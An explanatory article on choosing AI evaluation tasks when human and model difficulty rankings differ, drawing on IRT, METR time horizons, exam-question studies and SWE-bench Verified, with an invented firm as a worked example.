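# Choosing test tasks when human and model difficulty orderings diverge

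## Two ways to rank tasks by difficulty

In an AI evaluation, evaluators give a model a set of tasks and record which ones it completes. Developers use the results when they decide whether a model is safe to release, governments use them to judge dangers such as AI-assisted hacking, and forecasters use them to estimate how much human work AI could take over. All three groups care about the test tasks mainly as a guide to how the model would perform on other work, most of which nobody has tried it on yet.

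To make a claim about that other work, an evaluator defines a population of work (every bug report that a software firm receives in a year, say), picks or writes tasks to represent it, runs models on those tasks, and generalises from the score. The population is the *task distribution*, and the fixed set of tasks is the *task suite*. *New Report*, which the US standards agency NIST published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the suite, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider error bars because a different sample of questions would have given a different score.

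Those error bars account for chance in which tasks were drawn, but not for a suite whose tasks differ in kind from the work it stands for. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a shared label easily hides this difference. When a benchmark contains legal tasks and a law firm performs legal tasks, people take the shared label as a sign that the score carries over.

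"One-hour task" is a label of the same sort. If a model completes most of the one-hour tasks in a suite, whether it will complete most one-hour tasks elsewhere depends on how closely difficulty for people tracks difficulty for models.

### Difficulty for people

*Human difficulty* is how hard a task is for people. Nobody can observe it directly, so evaluators use proxies, which vary a good deal in quality.

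Timing people on each task is the most laborious method. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, pays skilled professionals, known as *baseliners*, to attempt its tasks against the clock. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's *human time* is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. This number depends on conventions. In a note on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) estimates that using an ordinary average would raise the times by about 25%, and says that treating failed attempts as evidence of a longer task would also raise them. The baseliners also start each task without prior knowledge of the project. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, and expects that someone already familiar with the project would be faster.

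Estimating how long a task would take requires less work than timing people as they do it. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), software developers estimated how long it would take to resolve each of 1,699 real bug reports and feature requests from public Python projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that when METR had engineers fix four of the issues labeled "under 15 minutes", they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four issues are far too few to recalibrate the labels, but they are a reason not to treat the estimates as measurements.

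Other stand-ins include the share of people who fail a question, the school grade it belongs to, an expert's rating, and, in hacking competitions, the time until the first human solved the challenge. Software teams sort tickets (written requests for a fix or a feature) into small, medium and large, and freelance markets put a price on them. All of these plausibly relate to effort, but they are not interchangeable. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared several human-based measures on standard question sets and found that they did not consistently agree even with one another.

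### Difficulty for models

*Model difficulty* is how hard a task is for AI models, inferred from which models succeed at it. The crudest measure is the share of models that fail, which is misleading when different models have attempted different tasks. Suppose half of a group of weak models failed one task and half of a group of strong models failed another. The failure rates are equal, but the second task is surely harder.

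*Item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical methods from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the items together. Its simplest member is the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each test-taker one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty, and relates them to the probability P of success:

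ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. When ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%. An ability one unit above the difficulty gives 73%, two units above gives 88%, and one unit below gives 27%. Researchers estimate the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of successes and failures. Predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would change none of them. The zero point is a convention, often the average ability.

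Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prefer IRT to raw failure rates because difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are as well as on how many fail. But if every model has attempted every task, IRT's Rasch model ranks the tasks in exactly the same order as their failure rates do. It improves on failure rates when some results are missing, which is common. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, had results for only 51% of their model-task pairs. They also used a richer version of IRT, which gives each task a second number for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.

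A fitted difficulty only summarizes who succeeded. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) fitted the Rasch model to the results of 497 AI agents (each a model together with the software through which it acts) on 5,230 tasks. They caution that this difficulty may also reflect strict grading, noise, the agents' familiarity with a task, and whether the task is feasible at all. For example, a task will look extremely hard if a broken grader rejects every answer, and easy if the models saw its solution in training.

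### Comparing the two orders

With two difficulty numbers for each task, one can ask how far the orders agree. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. Rank the n tasks from easiest to hardest for people, rank them again for models, and let d be the difference between a task's two ranks. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed orders, and near 0 for unrelated orders. If people rank five tasks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and models rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Ranks suit this comparison because minutes and log-odds have no common unit. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) explains that the measure depends only on the order of the items, so shifts in scale don't change it.

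Published measures of agreement between human and model difficulty vary widely. For a set of mathematics problems, *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.34 between human ratings and IRT difficulty for 35 models. On METR's tasks, Liu and colleagues found that a straight line relating model difficulty to the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81).

Both low and high correlations are hard to interpret on their own. A low correlation may mean that people and models find different things hard, or that difficulty was measured badly for one of them. NIST raises both possibilities for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for 22 models. A high correlation can be due largely to a wide range of tasks. METR's tasks take from seconds to many hours, and almost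 any sensible label will separate a ten-second task from a ten-hour one. Labels can be much less informative within a narrower range. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### An invented firm

An example where everything is known shows most clearly how this can affect a capability claim. The firm below and all its numbers are invented.

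The firm sorts its software tickets into small, medium and large. In every size class, half the tickets are *checkable*, meaning the request is clear and an automatic test can show whether the fix works. The other half depend on *unwritten context*, such as what a client said on the phone or why a colleague built the system in an odd way. Checkable tickets are much easier to turn into test tasks, so they make up 80% of each size class in an evaluator's test suite. Two models attempt the tickets.

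| | Share of the firm's tickets | Share of the suite | Model A solves | Model B solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 50% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Unwritten context | 50% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Model A would solve 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55% of the firm's tickets. Its score on the suite is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%, which is 21 points too high.

The suite has too many small tickets. Adjusting it to match the firm's mix of sizes would not change Model A's overall score, because the model scores 76% on small, medium and large tickets alike. The error lies within each size class, so matching by size cannot correct it.

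The suite also ranks the models in the wrong order. Model A scores 76% on the suite and Model B scores 72%, but Model B would solve 60% of the firm's tickets and Model A only 55%. The Rasch model can't represent this reversal. It gives each model a single ability, so a model that is better on one kind of ticket must also be better on the other.

Model A also has no 50% *time horizon*, the task length, in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. It succeeds on 55% of the firm's tickets whether they take a person ten minutes or two days, so there is no length at which its success rate falls to 50%. To define the measure, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) have to assume in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that success falls steadily as human time rises. An evaluator who fitted a falling curve to a noisy sample of these tickets might still get a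 time horizon, but it would reflect little except the noise.

Model A succeeds on 90% of checkable tickets (log-odds 2.2) and 20% of context tickets (log-odds −1.4), so in Rasch terms a context ticket is about 3.6 units harder for it than a checkable one. A large ticket is no harder for the model than a small one. Size ranks the tickets well enough by human difficulty, but it is unrelated to what makes them hard for the model.

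The example also shows a case where a theorem by Sun and colleagues does not apply. They prove that comparing two models on a test suite gives nearly the same result as comparing them on the target population if the suite and the population have nearly the same distribution of difficulties and the gap between the models changes smoothly with difficulty. The proof also requires a model to have the same success rate at a given difficulty in both places. That condition fails when ticket size is the measure of difficulty, because Model A's rate is 76% in one place and 55% in the other. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating difficulty from the models' own results. A firm has no such results for tickets that no model has attempted, but it does know their sizes, which is a large part of why human labels stay in use.

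Something similar may have happened with real tickets. OpenAI's developers flagged 38.3% of the issues they read as underspecified and 61.1% as having tests that might reject a valid fix, and OpenAI filtered out 68.3% in all. The best score of its model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the filtered one. Part of the rise could have come from a shift towards quicker fixes, but success also rose within individual time bands, most clearly in the two shortest. OpenAI attributes the rise to removing impossible tasks, which is a repair. Brand and Denain accept that the filter was necessary, but note that it also removed issues that more context might have made solvable, and left a somewhat biased set of clearly written ones. The filter probably did both, but the proportions can't be determined from the scores alone.

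### Three faults

A difficulty label can mislead in three ways, and each requires different evidence. Nguyen and Fithian include all three in a checklist for measures like METR's.

One problem is poor *predictiveness*, meaning that the label is little help in predicting whether models succeed. Ticket size in the invented firm is the extreme case. Price was nearly as uninformative on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI found that a job's value did not correlate with a model's success rate. Kwa, who would have expected price to be a decent proxy for engineers' hours, writes that he still does not know why. More often, the label is somewhat predictive. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, 76.3% of the tasks that take people more than two hours were hard for agents, as were 44.4% of those that take less than half an hour.

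A label can also lack *comparability*, the property that equal steps in the label are equal steps in model difficulty, even if it predicts success well over a whole suite. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is a tenfold increase in human time, and so is going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian find that, on METR's tasks, the first step is much easier for models than the second. So two tenfold gains on a chart of time horizons may represent quite different amounts of progress.

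The remaining fault is in the suite, which has few or no tasks of a kind that the population contains. METR acknowledges that its own tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with an existing code base.

An evaluator with enough tasks and models can detect poor predictiveness and poor comparability from the results, but may not be able to detect that a kind of task is missing. If the invented suite held only checkable tickets, Model A would score 90%, and no analysis of those results would reveal that the suite left out half of the firm's work. If the suite included even a few context tickets, an evaluator who had recorded each ticket's kind as well as its size could weight the two kinds equally and recover the true 55%.

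## Exam and benchmark questions ranked by people and by models

Short questions with one right answer allow the most direct comparison of human and model difficulty. Thousands of models have attempted the same questions, grading takes little effort, and for some exams the publisher knows how often real candidates got each question wrong.

Researchers have studied whether models get the same questions wrong as people do, and also whether models can predict which questions people will get wrong. These are easy to confuse. A model may be able to predict people's mistakes without making them, as a teacher can often tell which sums will trouble a class without finding them hard. An evaluator who picks test tasks by human difficulty needs models to do worse on the tasks people find harder, and a model's skill at predicting human difficulty is no evidence that they will.

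### School grades, expert ratings and length

Kordi and colleagues had by far the most data on models. They collected published results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results, and fitted the Rasch model separately to six question sets:

- ARC: school science
- GSM8K: arithmetic word problems
- MATH: competition mathematics
- MMLU-Pro: multiple-choice questions across academic subjects
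- BBH: assorted reasoning tasks that earlier models did badly on
- MuSR: puzzles set in long stories, such as murder mysteries

Between 4,354 and 5,870 models had attempted each set, and the sets ranged from 756 to 12,032 questions. The researchers also tried richer versions of IRT, but these gave odd results. For example, one put questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale.

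The researchers measured human difficulty using labels that came with the questions or features they could count. ARC had the most labels: a school grade, an expert rating of easy, medium or hard, and ratings on Bloom's taxonomy and Depth of Knowledge, two scales that teachers use to classify the thinking a question requires. MMLU-Pro distinguished high-school from college questions, and the two mathematics sets had a count of reasoning steps. The researchers also measured question and answer length for every set.

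| Human label | Question set | Rank correlation with model difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Question length | BBH | 0.42 |
| Grade, expert rating, Bloom, Depth of Knowledge | ARC | positive, below 0.3 |
| Reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MuSR | −0.13 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

Grade and expert rating, the labels closest to a human judgment of difficulty, correlated poorly with difficulty for models. The three highest correlations are for counts of words, characters or steps, but these are inconsistent across question sets. For example, longer answers were associated with harder questions in MATH and easier ones in MMLU-Pro.

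Human and model difficulty can differ widely on individual questions. One third-grade ARC question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest tenth for models, and Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mixtral 8x7B all got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river was in the easiest tenth for models. A high-school question in MMLU-Pro asks for the minimum sample size for an opinion poll. The standard formula gives 1,536.64, so the right answer is 1,537, but 1,536 is also an option. The same three models got this question wrong, and the nearby wrong option may be part of the difficulty.

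Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task difficult for models differs from what people consider hard. That may be right, but none of their labels is based on how often people failed a question. School grade, for example, mostly reflects when the curriculum reaches a topic, so an eighth-grade question can be easy for anyone who attended the lesson, even though some third-grade questions are tricky for third-graders. The weak correlations could therefore be due to poor labels as much as to any real difference between people and models.

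### Questions that students had already attempted

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* has much better data on people. Its difficulty values come from field tests, in which exam publishers try out questions on real students. It covers four exams. For one of them, the United States Medical Licensing Examination, more than 300 medical students attempted each question. The researchers gave the same questions to 21 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, and fitted a Rasch model to the results.

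| Exam | Questions | Rank correlation between student and model difficulty | Questions that 90% of models solved | The same share among the third hardest for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

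The medical result is the most striking. If an evaluator tried to make a demanding medical test by picking the third of the questions that students found hardest, the test would be only slightly harder for models than the whole exam. Nearly every model would solve seven in ten of the selected questions, compared with three in four across the whole exam.

Many questions were hard for students and easy for models, but the reverse was rare. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, the share that more than half of the models got wrong was 1.3% in SAT mathematics, 0.4% in Cambridge reading, and zero in the other two exams. The rolling-ball question may therefore be a poor guide to how newer models behave on exams.

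*How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) found a similar pattern in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. The difficulty scores people had given its problems correlated strongly with contestants' performance but were a poor match for measurements of models' solutions. Some of these measurements were of features like output length and the probabilities a model assigned to its own words, so the mismatch is only indirect evidence about which problems models fail.

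Human difficulty still carries some information about model difficulty on exam questions, more in mathematics than in medicine. All four exam correlations are positive, and in SAT mathematics the share of questions that nearly all models solved fell from 55% overall to 32% among those hardest for students. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* also cites work by Yunting Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2025), in which, under certain conditions, answers generated by models gave difficulty estimates close to those from human test-takers.

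### Predicting what people find hard

The researchers also showed the same 21 models each question with its correct answer and asked how difficult it was. Averaged over the models, the ratings had a rank correlation with student difficulty of 0.13 in medicine, 0.30 in Cambridge reading, 0.29 in SAT reading and writing, and 0.41 in SAT mathematics. Stronger models were not reliably better at rating difficulty. GPT-5 answered about 95% of the questions correctly, but its ratings had an average correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4.1.

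The researchers write that difficulty based on the models' actual answers matched students even worse than these ratings did. Their numbers do not really support this, because both measures average 0.28 over the four exams. Their claim that models could barely predict which questions they would get wrong is better supported. When a question that a model got wrong was paired with one it got right, the model had rated the first as harder only about 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

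Models predict question difficulty much better after training for it. Ormerod (2026), in *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities*, fine-tuned a model based on Qwen3.5 and used its probabilities for each answer option to estimate difficulty for test-takers. On questions held back from training, these estimates were far more accurate than those of regression-based methods. However, this ability may not transfer well to other tests. Helzerman and colleagues trained a smaller language model to predict difficulty scores, and it was reasonably accurate within one mathematics benchmark but worse on others.

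Even without such training, models contain a good deal of information about how difficult humans find questions. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) tested 60 models with linear probes. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes a question), with weights chosen to predict a label. The difficulty labels came from Easy2Hard-Bench (2024), which based them on student performance for problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and on model performance for GSM8K. The best probe reached a rank correlation of 0.88 with the student-based labels and 0.58 with the model-based ones. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that a linear probe could recover the annotated difficulty of olympiad-style problems.

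A probe tests whether information about a label is present in the activations, so the 0.88 doesn't show that models and people find the same problems hard. One could train a probe to recover the year of the contest, but its success wouldn't show that the model fails more often on problems from later years. The two labels were also on different questions, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.58 could have arisen because school word problems are harder to rank than contest problems.

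In a follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues removed this second problem by using both kinds of label on the same AMC questions. They trained probes on two Qwen models and on GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. The gap remained, with the probes reaching 0.83 to 0.87 for student difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate.

In that paper, a simple formula based on which words appear in the question reached 0.72 to 0.74 for student difficulty, without using activations or trying to solve the problem. Most of what the probe recovers about human difficulty is therefore visible in the wording, perhaps because harder topics have their own vocabulary.

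Lugoloobi and colleagues also correlated the success rates that the probes predicted for GPT-OSS-20B with student difficulty. The correlation had a magnitude of about 0.65 at low reasoning effort and about 0.45 at high effort. The probes predicted which questions the model would fail better than student difficulty did. The length of the model's reasoning followed student difficulty more closely than its failures did, and it wrote longer reasoning on problems that students found hard even when it could solve them reliably.

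### Do models agree with one another?

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* reports that, when rating question difficulty, the models agreed more with one another than with students, and that the stronger models agreed most. Models that give similar ratings, perhaps because they learned from similar text, may still get different questions wrong.

The 21 models' failures on the medical questions were, however, concentrated on a smaller group of questions than chance would produce. If each model had failed at random, at its own observed rate and independently of the others, about 61% of the questions would have had at most two models fail them. The actual share was 75.6%, with the same total number of failures. The questions that many models failed may be hard for models in general, or some of them may have faulty answer keys.

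Kordi and colleagues ran a better test, because they checked their difficulty estimates against models that were not used to produce them. They sorted each question set into ten equal groups by model difficulty and ran two newer Qwen3 models on all of them. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. Unlike the ranking by school grade, the model-based ranking therefore held for at least two models outside the population it came from.

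Their training experiments suggest that the ranking also reflects something about what models learn. They took seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, trained each on a single difficulty group, and tested it on the other nine. Gains were largest in neighboring groups and shrank with distance, and far from the training group the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest questions helped with other easy ones, but performance dropped off from about the middle of the range. On BBH, training on the hardest questions made models worse at easy ones. On ARC, models improved very little in any group. On GSM8K, Qwen models improved moderately, but Llama models mostly did not.

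Earlier studies disagreed about whether training on easy questions prepares a model well enough for hard ones. Kordi and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the earlier work relied on human difficulty labels, and a group of questions that is hard for people will contain many that are easy for models. Some of their training groups were small (about 76 questions each in MuSR), so the finer patterns may be unreliable. Still, they seem right that a good score on a benchmark of only very hard questions doesn't establish that a model will get easy ones right.

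### How much could noise and narrow ranges explain?

Noise in the labels lowers a correlation by an amount that can be calculated. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the basic formula in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one label × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the share of a label's variation that is not noise. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations under standard assumptions and a rough guide for rank correlations. If half the variation in a human label were noise and model difficulty had none, perfect underlying agreement would produce a correlation of 0.71. Grades and expert ratings could easily be at least that noisy as measures of what people find hard, so the ARC results are weak evidence.

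Noise in the students' pass rates can't explain the correlation of only 0.13 between human and model difficulty on the medical questions. With 300 students per question, the standard error of a pass rate is at most 2.9 percentage points. Even if the true pass rates had a standard deviation of only 10 points, more than 90% of the observed variation would be real. For a true correlation of 0.8 to appear as 0.13, about 97% of the variation in model difficulty would then have to be noise. Some of it surely is noise. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 78.0% on the medical questions, about the same as the much weaker Llama 2 13B at 77.5%, which suggests that some of o4-mini's failures had little to do with medicine. But 97% is hard to believe given how the models' failures cluster.

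The SAT questions have only three difficulty levels, so many are tied, but these ties limit the rank correlation only slightly. If the levels were equal in size and model difficulty agreed with them perfectly, the correlation would still be 0.94.

A narrow range of difficulty can lower the correlation more. Suppose human and model difficulty have a correlation of 0.8 over a wide range of questions, and an evaluator keeps only a band in which the standard deviation of human difficulty is 30% of its original value. If the relationship is linear with the same scatter throughout, the correlation within the band is 0.37, even though the people and models are the same.

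A similar problem arises when models solve nearly everything. For three-quarters of the medical questions, at least 19 of the 21 models answered correctly, so the order of those questions depends on whether zero, one or two models failed. Treating them all as tied would lower a perfect rank correlation to about 0.75, which leaves most of the drop to 0.13 unexplained. Weaker models, which would fail more of the questions, might have agreed better with the students.

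This ceiling also offers another explanation for the apparent divergence at higher reasoning effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret the drop from 0.65 to 0.45 as a sign that human and model difficulty diverge as models improve. But they estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from only five attempts per question, which allows six possible values, and more questions will reach five out of five as the model improves. Every method of predicting its success became less accurate as effort increased. The probe fell from 0.58 to 0.40, the word-based formula from 0.42 to 0.25, and question length from 0.30 to 0.19. One would expect all three to decline if the success rates had become harder to measure. There may well be a real divergence too, but these results can't separate it from the measurement problem.

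The −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro probably arises because answer length is a bad measure of human difficulty. Noise and a narrow range don't account for it, since neither would normally turn a solid positive relationship negative.

A low correlation within a narrow range of difficulty is a practical problem for someone choosing test tasks, even when its cause is purely statistical. The MATH questions that Kordi and colleagues used all come from Level 5, the benchmark's hardest level. The models' results still separate these questions into ten groups of increasing difficulty, but the human label is the same for every question, so it doesn't help in choosing among them.

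## Software tickets labelled by size or price

Software tickets are closer to paid work than exam questions, which take minutes and need no tools. To resolve a ticket, an agent has to find its way around a large code base, change it, and leave everything else working. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tickets that OpenAI released in August 2024, includes an estimate of how long each ticket would take a developer. The best models now solve nearly all of them, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But dozens of models attempted the benchmark before scores got that high, and researchers have examined the failures closely.

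### How a ticket became a test task

The tickets come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each starts from an issue that the project's developers resolved through a pull request, a proposed code change that others review before merging it. The pull request supplied the human fix and the tests. An agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but never sees the tests. It succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do.

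OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 such tasks, with three developers per task, and dropped any task in which even one developer found a severe flaw. It also asked the developers to estimate how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, and to assume that the task had no flaws. The estimates therefore exclude the time needed to learn a project or interpret an unclear ticket.

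Few long tickets survived the screening. The developers estimated that 22.2% of the 1,699 tasks, or about 377, would take more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, but only 45 are in the final set. That is about 12% of the long tasks, compared with roughly 34% of the shorter ones, presumably because a bigger change leaves more room for mistakes in the description and the tests.

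The remaining tasks were mostly small repairs. Brand and Denain report that 87% are bug fixes and that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. The human fix changed an average of 5 lines for tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes, 14 lines for those estimated at 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 lines for those estimated at one to four hours, so the time estimates follow the size of the change quite well.

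### Success by time band

*SWE-bench Verified*, by the evaluation company Vals AI, gives success rates by time band for 88 combinations of model and software, six of which are below. The company ran most of its tests with the same minimal agent software, which makes the models easier to compare. Its task counts for each band differ slightly from OpenAI's.

| Model | Under 15 min (194 tasks) | 15 min to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) | Over 4 hours (3) |
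|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 46% | 28% | 14% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 48% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 65% | 26% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 95% | 98% | 100% |

For most models, the bands predict success well. In all 77 entries ranked twelfth or lower, the success rate falls at each step through the first three bands. The last band has only three tasks, too few to support a conclusion. The pattern disappears at the top of the ranking, where GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and Kimi K3 all solved a slightly larger share of the one-to-four-hour tickets than of the shortest ones.

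Even where the bands predict success, they are not evenly spaced. GPT-5's log-odds of success are 1.7, 0.6 and −1.0 in the first three bands, a drop of 1.1 followed by a larger drop of 1.6. The middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, which METR used as the typical human time, is 3.9, 30 and 120 minutes. Human time therefore rises nearly eightfold at the first step and only fourfold at the second, so the larger drop in success comes with the smaller increase in time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 show the same pattern. One possible cause of this poor comparability is that the shortest tickets take people much longer than their label suggests.

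### Why METR's check gave a doubling time of 70 days

METR ran into this problem when it used SWE-bench Verified to check the trend from its own task suite. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports that the time horizon of leading models on METR's suite had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but on SWE-bench Verified it doubled about every 70 days.

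Much of that gap comes from the choice of period. The check used six models from late 2023 to the end of 2024, when progress on METR's own suite was also faster, with a doubling time of 104 days for the 2024 models. The choice of period does not explain the remaining difference between 104 days and 70.

Kwa and colleagues attribute it to the time estimates. They had contractors attempt six of the tickets. The four from the under-15-minute band, which METR had counted as 3.9 minutes each, took a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes. The two from the one-to-four-hour band, counted as 120 minutes each, averaged 131.6. METR's estimates therefore made the long tickets 31 times as long as the short ones, or about five doublings, but they took the contractors only four times as long, or two doublings.

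A weak model succeeds mainly on short tickets, so if the labels on those tickets are too low, its time horizon looks far too short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's suite, while o1, the strongest of the six models, had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. Because the early models' horizons were underestimated and the late ones' were not, the trend looks steeper than it was. Multiplying the 70-day doubling time by the ratio of five doublings to two would give about 170 days, which is more than the 104 days it should match. Six timed tickets are too few to support a real correction, but the error is clearly large enough to explain the gap between the two figures.

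Familiarity with the code would produce this kind of error. A newcomer has to learn the project however short the fix is, and an hour of learning makes a five-minute fix take many times longer but adds little to a day's work. METR saw this on issues from one of its own repositories. On three issues that took its maintainers 5 minutes each, contractors took 69, 81 and 93 minutes. On one that took a maintainer 20 minutes, a contractor took 113 and still didn't produce a fix that could be merged. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, but the extra time was similar, at 64 to 93 minutes.

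The 93-minute issue asked for simple comments in ten Python files. Models failed it in all of about 30 runs, which would be baffling for a five-minute task but was fairly ordinary at the time for a ninety-minute one.

### Small tickets that agents failed

Tickets within the same time band also vary a lot in difficulty. In Vals AI's results, Mistral Large 3 solved one of the three tickets in the band above four hours and failed about 85 of the 194 in the shortest band.

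*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) takes the closest look at such cases, analyzing the step-by-step records of 19 agents on all 500 tickets. Of these, 55 tickets were not solved by any agent. For 12 of them, the human fix changed at most ten lines in a single file. The OpenAI annotators had estimated that four of the 12 would take under 15 minutes and the other eight under an hour.

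Mehtiyev and Assunção compared these 12 tickets with 25 that had equally small fixes and that every agent solved. Patch size did not distinguish the groups. Of 90 features, five differed at the 5% significance level, and chance alone would produce four or five. The strongest difference is probably real, however. Fixes for the unsolved tickets had to make an average of 2.4 failing tests pass, compared with 1.2 for the solved ones.

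Reading the agents' work was more informative. The best agent found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten, but usually fixed the wrong thing. For example, the plotting library matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on certain screens, and one ticket reported that the resolution doubled again each time a user saved and reloaded a figure. The human fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure. The agent edited four files of display code to try to stop the doubling altogether. Mehtiyev and Assunção trace ten of the 12 failures to errors like this, where the agent treated a symptom or misjudged how far the fix should reach. A developer who knows the library would probably see where the change belongs, and the time estimate assumes some of that knowledge.

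Claude Opus 5 later failed only 15 of the 500 tickets in Vals AI's run, so it must have solved at least 40 of the 55 that all 19 agents had failed.

Across a wider range of tickets, the size and spread of the fix matter more. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) used 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories. An agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted each task about five times, and they trained a statistical model to predict whether it ever succeeded. Given a random pair of one solved and one unsolved task, the model rated the solved task as more likely to succeed 86% of the time. The best predictors were the number of lines the human fix deleted, the number of separate places it edited, and the distance between those places. Repository features alone, such as size and number of folders, did nearly as well (84%). However, tasks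 from the same repository appeared in both the training and the test data, so the model may have partly learned which repositories this agent tended to fail on.

The wording of the ticket was a poor predictor by itself, scoring 60% where guessing gives 50%. It mattered more for tasks of medium difficulty. But Al-Haque and Johnson measured grammar, such as pronouns with several possible referents and long chains of conjunctions. A ticket can be grammatical and still omit something the tests require, so their result doesn't show that vagueness is harmless.

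Patch size seems to have been less useful for stronger models on SWE-bench Verified. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) examined six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The number of lines they edited rose with the human time band but correlated only weakly with their errors. Measures of how much work went into understanding the code also correlated weakly with errors. These weak correlations are partly to be expected when most fixes are small and the models solve most of the tickets.

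Which tickets an agent fails depends mainly on its model and much less on the software around it. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that two agents running Claude Opus 4.5 in different software had the same outcome on 93% of tickets, though each solved only about 78%. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) also supports this. It splits an agent's ability into one part for the model and one for the software, and this predicted results about as well as a standard IRT model. Evaluators can therefore reuse difficulty estimates across agent setups with some confidence if the model stays the same.

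### Unstated requirements and the end of the benchmark

Some tickets were hard because the tests demanded things that the ticket did not mention. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tickets that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each ticket. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tickets:

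- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests insisted on a particular implementation. One ticket asked a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the ticket. A working fix that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One pull request had fixed three issues in a mathematics library, and the ticket described only one of them.
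- The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

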